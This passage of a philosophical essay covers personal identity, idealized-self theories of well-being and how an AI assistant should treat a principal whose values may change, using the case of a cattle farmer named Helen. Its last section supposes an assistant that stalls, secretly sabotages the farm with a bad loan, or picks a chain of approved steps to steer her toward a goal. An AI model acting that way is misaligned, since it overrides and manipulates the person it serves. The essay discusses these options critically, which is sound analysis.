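Phineas Gage was the railroad worker whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his brain in 1848 and his character got worse. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) asked whether they would have said so if he had improved. Tobia gave 140 people a story in which Phineas changes either from very kind to very cruel or from very cruel to very kind. In the story, Art thinks one man has changed, while Bart thinks the original Phineas no longer exists. Participants rated their agreement from 1 (strongly with Art) to 7 (strongly with Bart). The average was 3.26 when Phineas got worse and 2.61 when he got better.

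The two changes are equally large, so their size can't explain the difference. But both averages are below the midpoint of 4, which means people on the whole sided with Art even about the cruel Phineas.

Tobia also tested Parfit's story of the Russian nobleman in both directions, with another 140 people. In the reversed version, the young man opposes giving his land to the peasants but favors it when he is old. People were more willing to call the old man a different person when he had abandoned his socialism (3.63) than when he had adopted it (2.85). This result is weaker evidence about identity, because Art and Bart also disagreed about whether the wife was still bound by her promise. The peasants get the land if Bart is right in the original story and if Art is right in the reversed one, so the pattern could again come from sympathy for the peasants.

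Tobia finds a similar effect in Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, which comes close to describing an idealization because a man's intelligence is raised. Charlie Gordon, who has an intellectual disability, becomes brilliant after an operation and then loses his new abilities. One commentator sees the brilliant Charlie as the real one, previously suppressed, and another describes his decline as a moment of death. Yet Charlie ends up much as he began. The brilliant Charlie is also more selfish, so whether he is an improvement depends on how much one values intelligence.

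### How many people are in the story?

Psychologists disagree about what such answers mean. *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity* (De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues, 2018) takes them almost at face value. It argues that people believe everyone has a morally good essence. When a cruel man becomes kind, people think this essence has emerged and he has found himself, but when a kind man becomes cruel, they think he is gone. The paper adds that this belief accounts for people's judgments of identity, while their ratings of how similar the man is before and after the change do not. It treats his keeping the same passport and birthday as a matter of legal identity.

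Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom answer in *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?* that the person obviously doesn't die. They agree that people see getting worse as a bigger change than getting better. But someone can think kindness is the most important thing about Bob without thinking he would cease to exist if he lost it. They compare calling Phineas Gage "no longer Gage" to saying "I'm just not myself today", which nobody means literally. If surgeons put Fred's brain into the body of Bob, who had died, we would give the patient a new name and legal identity, but we don't do this for people who turn cruel.

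English makes the dispute hard to settle because "the same person" can mean one individual or someone who hasn't changed much. (Lithuanian has a different expression for each.) In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues gave 301 people a version of Tobia's story and found the usual difference between improvement and deterioration in the ratings of Art and Bart. To avoid the ambiguity, they also asked how many people the story described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors. Excluding the 33 participants who answered three or more, 93 percent of those who read about an improvement and 92 percent of those who read about a deterioration answered one.

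They did the same with Jim's operation and kept 171 of 183 participants. In the table, a higher rating means stronger disagreement with the claim that the patient is still Jim.

| What Jim lost | Rating in the original study | Rating in the new study | Counted one person in the new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | 1.9 | 86% |
| His memories | 3.7 | 2.7 | 91% |
| His moral conscience | 4.8 | 3.2 | 93% |

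People were least willing to call the patient "still Jim" when he had lost his conscience, although the difference from losing his memories wasn't statistically significant this time. When participants counted the people in the story, their answers went, if anything, the other way. Those differences weren't significant either, and the group that read about an unchanged Jim was the least likely to count one person, so the answers other than one look like noise. Participants might have counted one person because the story names only one patient. But they also agreed strongly that the man after the operation was born in Chicago, where Jim had grown up, and they shouldn't have agreed if they thought he was somebody new.

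This is good evidence that ordinary people think a person can survive a complete change of moral character, but it doesn't settle what they mean when they say he isn't the same person. Urminsky and Bartels give the example of someone with a grandmother in severe mental decline, who might say both that they lost her long ago and that they visited her today, without feeling inconsistent. In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Joshua Knobe points out that nobody would refuse to let the man after the accident withdraw money from Phineas's account. He suggests that a name like "Phineas" may work the way words like "scientist" seem to. A researcher who fakes her data has a job as a scientist, but people may say she isn't really a scientist, because she has given up what they think science is for.

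### Whose true self?

If people use "the same person" partly to praise or blame, their judgments about whether someone is the same person should depend on what they value. Newman, Bloom and Knobe tested this in 2014 by asking about the "true self", the deepest and most essential part of a person. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of the 2014 studies with 803 Americans. The original studies had 130 and 201 participants.

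In the first study, people read about someone who had changed for the better, for the worse or in a neutral way, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. They said whether the change came from the person's true self, from a surface self learned from others, or from neither. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, 2.14 of the four bad ones and 1.46 of the four neutral ones. The difference was smaller than in the original study, and people still attributed about half of the bad changes to the true self. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people think a person's essence is only good.

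The second study was about politics. It included changes that conservatives tend to favor, such as an atheist becoming religious or an unpatriotic person becoming patriotic, and changes that liberals tend to favor, such as a sexist coming to treat men and women equally. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how much the change had come from a true self that was there all along.

| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
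|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives were each more likely to see a true self in changes they approved of, and this effect was far larger than in the original study. Ratings of the conservative changes fell steadily from 7.03 among the most conservative people to 4.34 among the most liberal.

Two other findings fit the same explanation. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people with more psychopathic traits give morality less weight, or no extra weight, when they judge identity, which we would expect if people look for whatever they themselves care about. It also cites research in which both moral improvement and moral decline disrupted identity more than memory loss did. In the pill study too, people thought that no longer being a jerk would change someone as much as losing their empathy (both 64 percent). So people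 notice that an improved person has changed, even if they are more willing to say that he has become himself.

These results are poor evidence about what identity is. Whether an atheist who finds religion is still the same person can't depend on whether a conservative or a liberal is judging. Tobia leaves open whether the direction of a change does help determine if someone is the same person. To keep this from depending on politics, one would have to say which changes are truly improvements. A full information account can't do that without circularity, because it relies on the idealized self to find out what would be an improvement.

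Participants in most of these experiments judged changes in strangers, and Tobia notes that people may judge their own changes differently. The man who despises tenderness would probably say that the doting father had replaced him, but a few years after the birth of his first child, he might say that he had finally become himself.

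## Why should the idealized self's wishes bind the actual person?

Even if the doting father is the same person as the young man who despised tenderness, the young man might still ask why he should do what the father would want. People can become bad judges of their own affairs without becoming someone else, so identity alone doesn't give the father authority.

Having authority over someone doesn't seem to require being the same person either. A woman on an unfamiliar mountain turns back because her guide tells her the snow above them is about to slide. She met him that morning and they may have nothing else in common, but he knows the snow and she wants to get home alive.

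The guide's authority has limits, though. If she refuses to turn back and the guide ties her up and carries her down, it may not satisfy her to hear that she would have agreed had she known what he knew. Enoch (2017) examines this kind of defense in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*. A doctor might use it after giving blood to an unconscious patient, or a passerby after holding a stranger back from an unsafe bridge. One objection is that consent is a power people have to exercise, so consent that someone merely would have given "is no consent at all". Another is that the imagined consent adds nothing to the justification. The patient would consent because she wants to go on living and has people and projects she cares about. If the transfusion is permissible because she would consent, and she would consent for these reasons, then the reasons seem to make it permissible by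 themselves.

Both objections apply to idealized selves. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveler, hasn't agreed to drink clear fluids just because Lonnie-Plus would want him to, and his dehydration seems to be reason enough to drink them. Enoch still thinks hypothetical consent can matter when it comes from commitments central to the person. For example, a doctor may have a reason to withhold blood from an unconscious patient whose faith forbids transfusions, even if the doctor thinks the faith is mistaken. Enoch distinguishes two things people value in autonomy, *nonalienation* (roughly, having lives that fit their deepest commitments) and *sovereignty* (roughly, having the final say). He argues that hypothetical consent can help with nonalienation but not with sovereignty. If he is right, an idealized self's approval might show that a plan suits the actual person, but it can't replace her decision.

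### Goods that leave a person cold

The idealized self's approval shows that a plan suits the actual person only if the two care about similar things, and Rosati argued in 1995 that they may not. She held that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle describes a similar intuition that the ends by which we judge a life shouldn't be completely alien to the person living it. Shemmer quotes two versions of Rosati's requirement. In the stronger one, you must feel a little attraction on learning that you would want something for yourself under ideal conditions, even if the thing itself still doesn't attract you. In the milder one, you need only care that it would matter to you under those conditions.

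An ideal advisor might fail to meet either version. Norlin describes a woman without empathy who freely tells her friends their faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how uncomfortable this makes them, and will then probably want her to be gentler, but she may not care. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order black bottom pie.

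Railton asks what the idealized self would want the actual self to want, which works well for the pie. An idealized advisor who loves chocolate but knows that the woman hates it would want her to order something else. The approach works less well for the friends. The advisor can warn her that they will stop inviting her out, and she will listen if she likes company. But the advisor also cares about the friends' feelings for their own sake, and has to decide whether to want this for a woman who can't care about them that way. Telling the advisor to want what is best for her would be circular, because the advisor's wishes are supposed to determine what is best for her. Shemmer notes that requiring the advisor to be benevolent would be circular in the same way.

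Shemmer's best version of the theory lets the advisor recommend a desire only if the actual person could reasonably adopt it, or if someone they have good reason to trust could see why they should. The man who mistakes petrol for gin is an easy case, since he wants to stay alive and a chemist could test the glass. Shemmer's harder case is a man who hates gay people, but whose fully informed self came to respect them after being stranded on an island with a gay man for two weeks, and now wants to move to San Francisco. This advisor thinks the actual man would be much happier without his prejudice, and most readers would agree. But losing it wouldn't serve anything he now wants, and he would probably conclude that the island had driven his informed self mad. The advisor therefore can't recommend the change, and Shemmer concludes that the theory conflicts with ordinary beliefs about well-being.

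He may underrate ordinary evidence. If the man learned that nearly everyone with his background was glad to have lost the same prejudice, he would have some reason to take the advice seriously. But he could reply that people tend to approve of a change once it has given them new standards.

Sobel thinks something can be good for people without appealing to them in advance. Someone who would love butter pecan ice cream but has never tried it has no reason to find it alien, and travelers happily ask locals where to eat. That seems right for ice cream, because the person already has a palate that would enjoy it. But the woman without empathy may have no comparable capacity to appreciate her friends' feelings, and her advisor has to acquire that capacity to advise her.

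Beaulieu replies that people's ideals are part of their motives, so a blunt woman who wishes she were kinder already has a reason to listen to a kinder version of herself. This is a good answer for people who have such an ideal, but the man who despises tenderness has the opposite one. If a person's ideals determine which changes are legitimate, his legitimate advisor would be a version of himself even less tender than he is now.

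One could also drop Rosati's requirement. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments she gives for it and concludes that none succeeds. If so, close friendship might be good for the woman even if she could never care about it. But subjectivists can hardly accept this, because they base people's good on their desires partly to keep that good from being alien to them.

### Why idealize at all?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), Enoch asks what justifies appealing to idealized desires rather than the desires people already have. He uses the example of charging a watch, which makes sense because a watch can be wrong about the time. But if the right kind of wanting is what makes something good for a person, there is no independent answer for idealized desires to track.

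As Sobel presents it, Enoch's challenge is a dilemma. A theory that counts actual desires has a clear rationale but gives absurd results, such as that milk is good for Lonnie, while one that counts idealized desires gives better results but seems to have no rationale of its own. If its defenders choose the idealization because it gives the right results, they seem to be relying on some other standard of what is right. They might reply that people ordinarily trust their desires more when well informed. Enoch thinks people do this because they implicitly believe in values that don't depend on their desires. He concedes that his arguments don't work against philosophers who openly set out to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel observes that many prominent defenders of idealization, including Railton, do that.

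Sobel also offers a rationale for idealizing that he thinks Enoch overlooked, which is that informed desires are "more genuinely for their object". He imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which she could never have with this man. If she still wanted to marry him after learning what it would be like, her desire would be for the actual marriage. The idealization does track independent facts, but they are facts about what each option would be like, not about which option is good. Similarly, nobody running Sobel's careful ice cream tasting needs to know in advance which flavor should win. Sobel adds that someone who wanted to rig a theory would be unlikely to pick an idealization whose results are so difficult to discover.

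Enoch wasn't persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's rationale works well in the sweetheart case, where the woman's standards stay the same and she only needs to know more about the marriage. But it doesn't determine whose informed desires should count. A devout woman and her atheist brother may both know exactly what Sunday mass is like, yet she longs for it and he is bored by it. Both are responding to mass as it really is. A transformative experience can produce the same disagreement between two stages of one life, and an accurate understanding of the options won't settle it.

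The rationale also justifies only the part of an idealization that supplies information, so Yudkowsky's condition that people be more like who they wished they were needs some other defense. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked the very different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory.

Enoch's critics can also point to color, which Norlin describes as a model for theories of this kind. On a standard account, something is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. People's responses then help determine what is yellow, yet nobody is suspicious when a shopper takes a scarf to the window to see it in daylight. So it can make sense to choose good conditions for a response even when there is no further fact for it to track. But the comparison works partly because people agree on daylight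 and have little reason to dispute it. They would disagree much more about the conditions under which Martin should choose between the monastery and Ana, because different conditions could lead him to a different life.

### Choosing the conditions

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines a view he had leaned toward, that what is valuable for someone is whatever they would value after idealization. He considers three ways to choose the idealization: defending one without appealing to the person's attitudes, going by their actual attitudes, or going by the attitudes they would have once idealized. He comes to doubt that any of these can give the view the authority many people want from it.

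If a robot's goal were written in its memory, engineers could make the robot more intelligent and check that the goal stayed the same. But they could also read the goal directly, so they would not need to idealize the robot to find out what it was. People have no goal written in their memories, and if their values are defined as whatever idealization produces, a theorist can't require the idealization to leave those values unchanged.

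Full information looks like the best candidate for a condition that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Someone who knew everything would never need to delay a decision in case they learned something relevant. Carlsmith finds this attractive but raises a problem. The owner of a sick old dog could ask whether the dog would want to be put to sleep if it knew everything. Few owners would trust the answer, because a dog that understood everything would hardly be a dog anymore. Defenders of full information have to explain why humans are different. They might say that people, unlike dogs, often want to know more and wonder what they would think if they did. But this reply depends on people's attitudes, and some people would rather keep a comforting falsehood.

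Full information may also leave a person just as torn as before. In a view associated with David Hume, people can learn from facts how to get what they want, but not what to want for its own sake. If so, a woman who can't decide between protecting her brother and telling the truth about him could know everything and still not decide. The idealization would need something more to produce an answer, such as calm, empathy or a preference for simple principles, and each of these could favor some values over others. Physicists can test whether simple theories make better predictions, but nobody can run a similar test on values if there is no independent truth about them, so the success of simple principles in physics may not justify preferring them here.

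So perhaps each person's actual attitudes should determine the conditions for idealizing them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual conditions, such as full information, time to ponder and freedom from pressure, are preferences about preferences, or *meta-preferences*. Not everyone shares them. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and the paper cites research in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones. People also care how their preferences change. A man might be glad to lose his taste for cigarettes but still object if an app had removed it with hidden messages.

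It isn't obvious that meta-preferences should override other preferences. Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who wants a co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't. Most people would remove the cruel desire from her idealized self. But her wish to be rid of it is just another desire, and Carlsmith asks why it should take priority. A kind man might wish he were ruthless enough to get ahead at work. If most people would favor his kindness over that wish, they may be favoring kindness in Harriet's case too, rather than her meta-preference. Franklin and colleagues also note that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If a woman loves opera but faintly wishes she had a cheaper hobby, her idealized self should still go to the opera.

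People can also be as conflicted about how to reflect as they are about what to want. Someone who admires both cool detachment and passionate commitment is like a committee divided over its voting rules, which can't settle the matter by agreeing to use the best rule. Even someone with a clear preference about how to reflect might be wrong. A man of twenty might want his idealized self to consider only ideas that fit the creed he grew up with. If his wish determines the procedure, nobody can tell him the procedure is a mistake, but his friends would probably want to say that he would reject it if he knew more.

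His friends are now appealing to his idealized attitudes, which leads in a circle. Someone has to decide how to idealize him before finding out which idealization he would choose. One way out is to require only that the procedure approve of itself in the following sense. Let I(A) be the person who results from putting A through idealization I. Then I passes if

I(A) would choose I for A.

This test is far too easy to pass. If the altruist's idealization includes reading the egoist novel, she ends up an egoist who is glad she read it. If it leaves the novel out, she remains an altruist who is glad she didn't. Both procedures pass, and so would brainwashing that made her care only about paperclips, as long as it also made her grateful for the brainwashing.

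A stricter test would also require A to approve of the procedure beforehand. This rules out the brainwashing and, if the altruist dreads what the novel would do to her, the novel as well. But reflecting only within his creed would still pass the test for the twenty-year-old, because he would approve of it both before and after. Requiring approval both times protects people from changes they fear, including changes that would correct their mistakes.

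A procedure could instead include more checking. Carlsmith imagines letting ten copies of himself think for a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years checking each step. He wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or a further group to check the checkers. A real inquiry can stop when it runs out of time or money, but here the result is supposed to define what is valuable for him. Any stopping point therefore seems arbitrary if a longer inquiry would give a different answer.

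### Deciding whom to listen to

Carlsmith thinks idealized selves can still offer some guidance. He expects hardly any plausible version of himself to want to spend his life eating bricks or torturing cats, so he thinks doing so would be a mistake. But where his idealized selves disagree, he thinks he has to choose which to defer to, and how far.

Carlsmith also argues that even an idealized self must at some point decide without deferring to a better one. Suppose a woman should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed. Once she is fully informed, she should do whatever she would do in exactly her situation, but that is what she is trying to decide. Carlsmith thinks actual people must sometimes decide without deferring too, and that they partly create their values when they do.

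A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self. Even if he would become like Voldemort under conditions he considered ideal, he can decide for himself what to do about it.

This is reassuring for the friend, but it makes it harder to say when someone is wrong to reject an idealized self. Carlsmith accepts that people can be mistaken about how to get what they value, so a drinker who wants to live is wrong to ignore a warning about his liver. But on Carlsmith's view, the man who despises tenderness could hear exactly how much he would love his children and decide, without making a mistake, that he doesn't want to become that person.

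Carlsmith's favorite advisor is an imaginary ghost of himself. The ghost has unlimited time and patience, can go anywhere in space and time, and can replay history with changes. It isn't much more intelligent than he is, and he trusts it partly because he understands what it is. He imagines letting the ghost copy itself, meet anyone who has lived or could have lived, experiment on its own mind and build a whole "ghost civilization". Early on, he would be strongly inclined to do what the ghosts recommend. As they become harder to understand, his trust fades, and eventually he also loses the sense that they could be right or wrong about what matters to him. He could still decide to follow them, but he thinks this would be more an act of creation than a discovery.

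Carlsmith's distrust is understandable, but the ghosts' strangeness alone isn't much evidence that they have gone wrong. A medieval farmer wouldn't have understood why anyone would scratch cowpox into a healthy child's arm, but he could have counted how many of the children later survived smallpox. The ghosts could earn Carlsmith's trust on medicine or engineering in the same way, but less easily on their ultimate values, because there he has no agreed result to check.

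People who expect reflection to converge would worry less about strangeness. If every careful way of reflecting led to the same values, it wouldn't matter which way a person chose, and further checking would eventually stop changing the answer. The small studies of deliberation offer little support for convergence, since the order of questions can sway even philosophers, and the Dallas voters largely drifted back to their old positions. Convergence might also have a bad cause. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information.

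One argument for deferring treats it as a safe bet. If reflection converges, people who refuse to defer will miss the answer, and if it doesn't, there was no right answer to miss. But this ignores what people with strong convictions could lose. Suppose a woman has taught refugees for twenty years and thinks there is a 10% chance that reflection converges. By her present values, deferring would be worth 50 if it does, but she would lose 10 if it doesn't, because she would have given up work she believes in for an arbitrary result. The expected value of deferring is then

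0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 10 = −4.

It would be 5 for someone with no firm convictions to lose, so the bet makes more sense for people who don't yet know what they value.

Moral realists, who think some things are good whatever anyone wants, have an easy answer to Enoch's question. They think reflecting under better conditions makes a person's judgments more reliable, as charging the watch does for its readings. The idealized self would have authority because it is reliable, like the mountain guide, and an equally reliable stranger would have just as much. Realists would tell Carlsmith to ask how carefully the ghosts had reasoned, however strange their conclusions were. But realists need some way to tell when reflection is reliable, and people can't check their conclusions about value the way they can check a watch against the sun.

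Realism also makes Rosati's worry more pressing. A realist could tell the man who despises tenderness that loving his children would be good for him, whatever he thinks of it now. The man might believe this and still not want children.

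## What should an AI track when its principal may change?

A person can believe that something would be good for her and still refuse it, and an AI that works for her must then choose how to act. Suppose Helen raises cattle on land her family has farmed for four generations and asks her AI assistant to plan a larger herd. The assistant predicts that after twenty years of reflection she would consider raising animals for slaughter a terrible wrong and would want the farm turned into woodland. Today she finds that idea repellent and thinks anyone who wanted it would be betraying her parents' work.

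Suppose also that the prediction is good. The assistant could plan the herd anyway, start steering Helen toward the woodland, argue with her or stall. A prediction about the more distant future might be stranger. After a thousand years of thought, with a much larger mind, she might want the fields covered with rings of white stones, for reasons nobody alive could follow.

### When a distant self may only say no

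In his 2004 proposal, Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far an AI should trust an extrapolated wish. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

*Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is. If Helen's reflection led to woodland in six simulations out of ten and to a larger herd in the other four, her volition would have a lot of spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't. *Distance* covers both how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present person and how firm the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, Helen would readily agree once somebody explained. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible.

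Yudkowsky says that a long-distance wish is "blankly incomprehensible" rather than outrageous. By that standard, Helen's woodland is only at a medium distance, because she understands the idea and hates it. The white stones are much further away, even though they disgust her less.

He then imagines that people's unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% chance of attaching a huge value to cheesecake, for no reason anyone today can understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Spread and distance should weaken a remote self's "do this" much faster than its "don't do that". If spread and muddle get too high, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess.

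The rule makes sense partly because a veto usually leaves more options open than an order. If Helen could use her land in ten ways, a veto on one leaves nine, while an order to adopt one rules out the other nine. A mistaken veto therefore usually does less harm than a mistaken order. This advantage disappears when there are only two options. If a woman of forty-two is deciding whether to have a child, a veto on having one amounts to an order to remain childless, and waiting a few years may have the same result.

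Vetoes can also become too powerful if too many selves hold one. Suppose there are a hundred ways Helen might turn out, and each resulting self has an independent 3% chance of objecting to a plan. The probability that at least one objects is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Yudkowsky avoids this by requiring some agreement even for a veto, though less than for a command. The cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues proposed doesn't avoid it, because any set of preferences the person could come to have can block a plan.

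CEV might leave Helen's farm alone, since it acts only where people's wishes cohere, and Yudkowsky thought it should choose a few background rules for everyone instead of optimizing individual lives. But Arbital argues that if a small group strongly opposes hurting animals and hardly anyone else cares much about continuing to do it, the group should be able to prevent it. An AI following CEV might then close the farm whatever Helen would come to think.

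Yudkowsky had doubts about his safeguard before he finished the essay. He came to see CEV mainly as a way to find out what system people would want, and he worried that rules requiring broad agreement would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He therefore made the rules about coherence and influence, including the easier veto, optional. Extrapolated selves that agreed strongly enough might rewrite the whole procedure, and those whose power the veto rule was meant to limit could help repeal it.

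Arbital doesn't recommend coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for anyone's first attempt at a very advanced AI, because even "know more" is a complicated and value-laden instruction. Arbital suggests starting with a system that carries out limited tasks.

### Leaving the reflection to the person

The assistant could instead plan the herd and leave the reflecting to Helen. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, comes close to this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval, and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". According to the passage, GPT should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think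 more carefully. For example, it can mention that someone might regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user may eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

Under this policy, Helen's assistant would plan the larger herd. It might ask whether she had considered how she would feel about the farm in twenty years, but it couldn't quietly recommend a bad loan so that the expansion would fail.

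The email is a much easier case than Helen's. Its sender will probably regret it by the next morning, by standards she already has, and a night's sleep changes a person much less than twenty years of thought. But the passage sets no limit on how far ahead the model should look. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have answers too obvious to show what a model should do in difficult cases.

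The Spec extends the same approach to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself, so a model also shouldn't act on its own guess about what OpenAI would eventually want. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. This is because OpenAI would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society. An assistant that sabotaged Helen's herd for ethical reasons would likewise be deciding a moral question for her.

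Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses reflective endorsement to test whether a person's reliance on Claude is acceptable, a narrower question than what the person should value. Helen might approve, on reflection, of letting Claude keep her accounts without ever learning bookkeeping herself, but that wouldn't settle whether she should keep cattle. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as mostly rules of action and the constitution as a document about character and virtue.

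Neither document guarantees what a model will do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news article, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Even a model that followed the policy perfectly would influence Helen's reflection. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models following the Spec should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and should use past conversations and memories as evidence of what those people want. Suppose Helen asks what she should think about before expanding. The assistant could begin with interest rates, research on pain in cattle, or a story she once told it about her grandfather. All three may be relevant, but she has only an hour before milking, so the assistant has to choose what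 comes first. Its choice may affect what she decides.

*Constructive Alignment* argues that merely asking people what they prefer helps to form the preference. It cites experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people judged a medical treatment more favorably when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, although the outcomes were identical. The paper's model of a conversation is

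(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ).

Here x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences and b their beliefs, all of which may change from one moment t to the next. The probabilities P depend on the AI's action a and on m, the way the system presents information and asks questions. Designers choose m, so a product's layout might change Helen's preferences even if the AI's actions weren't aimed at changing them.

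Arbital discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could predict what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. But if the answer varies wildly with how the helper explains the problem, Arbital suggests something simpler, such as letting them choose their own toppings. Helen's assistant could run the same check by simulating several honest ways of raising the subject of slaughter. If she ended up wanting woodland after some of them and cattle after others, the prediction would depend more on the presentation than on Helen. The check would miss any influence common to all the presentations, such as a friendly voice and unlimited patience.

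Some people may want an AI to help them change. *Positive Alignment* distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them act on their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets or enforces those goals. Users who only want their instructions followed could choose a system that does that. The distinction is helpful, but it doesn't settle how much a user has authorized. If Helen asks the assistant to make her a more thoughtful farmer, she is probably thinking of soil and water. She hasn't agreed to conversations that end with her giving up the farm, so the assistant would need to ask her again as they moved away from what she had in mind.

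### Approval at every step

One way to keep asking is to divide the change into steps and let Helen approve each one before it happens. She agrees to read about how cattle behave. After reading, she agrees to visit the slaughterhouse, and after the visit she agrees to spend a month with a farmer who gave up livestock. Twenty steps later she wants the woodland, and no one has made her accept anything she found repellent at the time.

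But some steps might mislead her without anybody noticing. A film may exaggerate, or she may agree with the assistant because she is lonely and enjoys its company. If each of the twenty steps carries an independent 5% chance of an undetected corruption, the probability that the whole chain is sound is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

To be 90% sure of the whole chain, she would need to reduce the risk at each step to about 0.5%. Taking smaller steps helps only if the risk per step shrinks by more than the step size does. Forty steps with a 2.5% risk each again give about a 36% chance that the whole chain holds.

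Real errors may not be independent. Suppose 5% of assistants have a flaw that corrupts every step and the rest corrupt none. Each step still carries a 5% risk, but 95% of the chains are sound, and the remaining users are misled throughout. The calculation also assumes that nobody recovers. If a corrupted Helen had a 20% chance at each later step of noticing and correcting the problem, she would have about an 80% chance of thinking soundly after the twentieth step.

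The chance of recovery therefore matters a lot, and other people can improve it. Helen's brother hasn't taken the steps with her, so he may notice that she has started repeating the assistant's phrases. He can't help much if one of the corrupted steps made her distrust him.

Her approval also wouldn't prevent the assistant from steering her. If it can choose which of three next steps to offer each time, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, routes through twenty steps. Helen might approve every step on many of them, and these routes could end in very different places. An assistant programmed to reach the woodland could search for a route on which she would always agree, and so could one programmed to sell cattle feed. Her twenty approvals would show only that she found each step acceptable when she took it, not that she would have reached the same view on her own.

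The assistant could tell her at the start where the route is likely to lead. Since she finds the woodland repellent, she might then refuse even to read about cattle, and miss learning something she would have valued. But if the assistant doesn't tell her, she will have good reason to feel manipulated when she finds out. It seems better to tell her and accept that she may stop, because her approval of a step means little if the assistant has hidden the most important thing it knows about it.

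### Judging how a change happens

An AI could focus less on who approves of a change in its principal and more on what causes it. Arbital argues that an AI can't learn what is right just by predicting what people will think in a thousand years. The AI would affect their views, and without the AI, people might accidentally make themselves blissful while altering their brains. Arbital would instead count changes that come from better knowledge, argument and self-understanding, as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does.

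People can accept such a test without agreeing on the result. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but trust the same experimental method. Helen and her vegetarian sister might similarly agree that facts about pain in cattle should count, even if each expects them to support her side. They might find it harder to agree on which other influences should count.

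*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes several ways in which people's preferences change. In Helen's case they might look like this:

| Kind of change | How it might happen to Helen |
|---|---|
| Learning | She reads that cattle feel more pain than she had thought |
| Reflection | She realizes that she would never treat her dog the way she treats a calf |
| Volition | She gives up meat for a year to see whether she can come to care more about animals |
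| Drift | She makes new friends who don't eat meat, and gradually loses her taste for it |
| Adaptation | The only slaughterhouse nearby closes, and she starts to like the idea of trees |
| Transformation | She nurses a sick calf for three weeks and can't bear to sell any of the herd |

The paper's remedy for ignorance is to aim at informed preferences. This covers preference changes that come from learning and perhaps reflection. Changes from drift, volition and transformation are more difficult because they don't make the new preferences more informed or rational than the old ones. Adaptation raises a further problem when people adjust to oppressive or addictive surroundings.

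This seems right about drift, but Helen's experience with the calf is harder to classify. By Paul's definition, a transformative experience always teaches something, and Helen now knows what it is like to keep a frightened animal alive. She has also come to love the calf, which is different from gaining information. To apply the test, the assistant would have to count what she learned and set aside her attachment, though both came from the same three weeks and she may not have been able to learn this without becoming attached.

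*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that a general-purpose assistant follow society's agreed standards for a good assistant instead of trying to satisfy one set of preferences. A good assistant admits that it is uncertain what a person values. When a choice is hard, it helps them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets their values grow through acceptable forms of exploration, reflection, volition "or even drift", and doesn't manipulate or restrict them. The assistant wouldn't interfere if Helen lost her taste for meat among her new friends, but it couldn't pick those friends in order to change her mind. Much depends on what counts as acceptable, which the paper leaves for society to decide.

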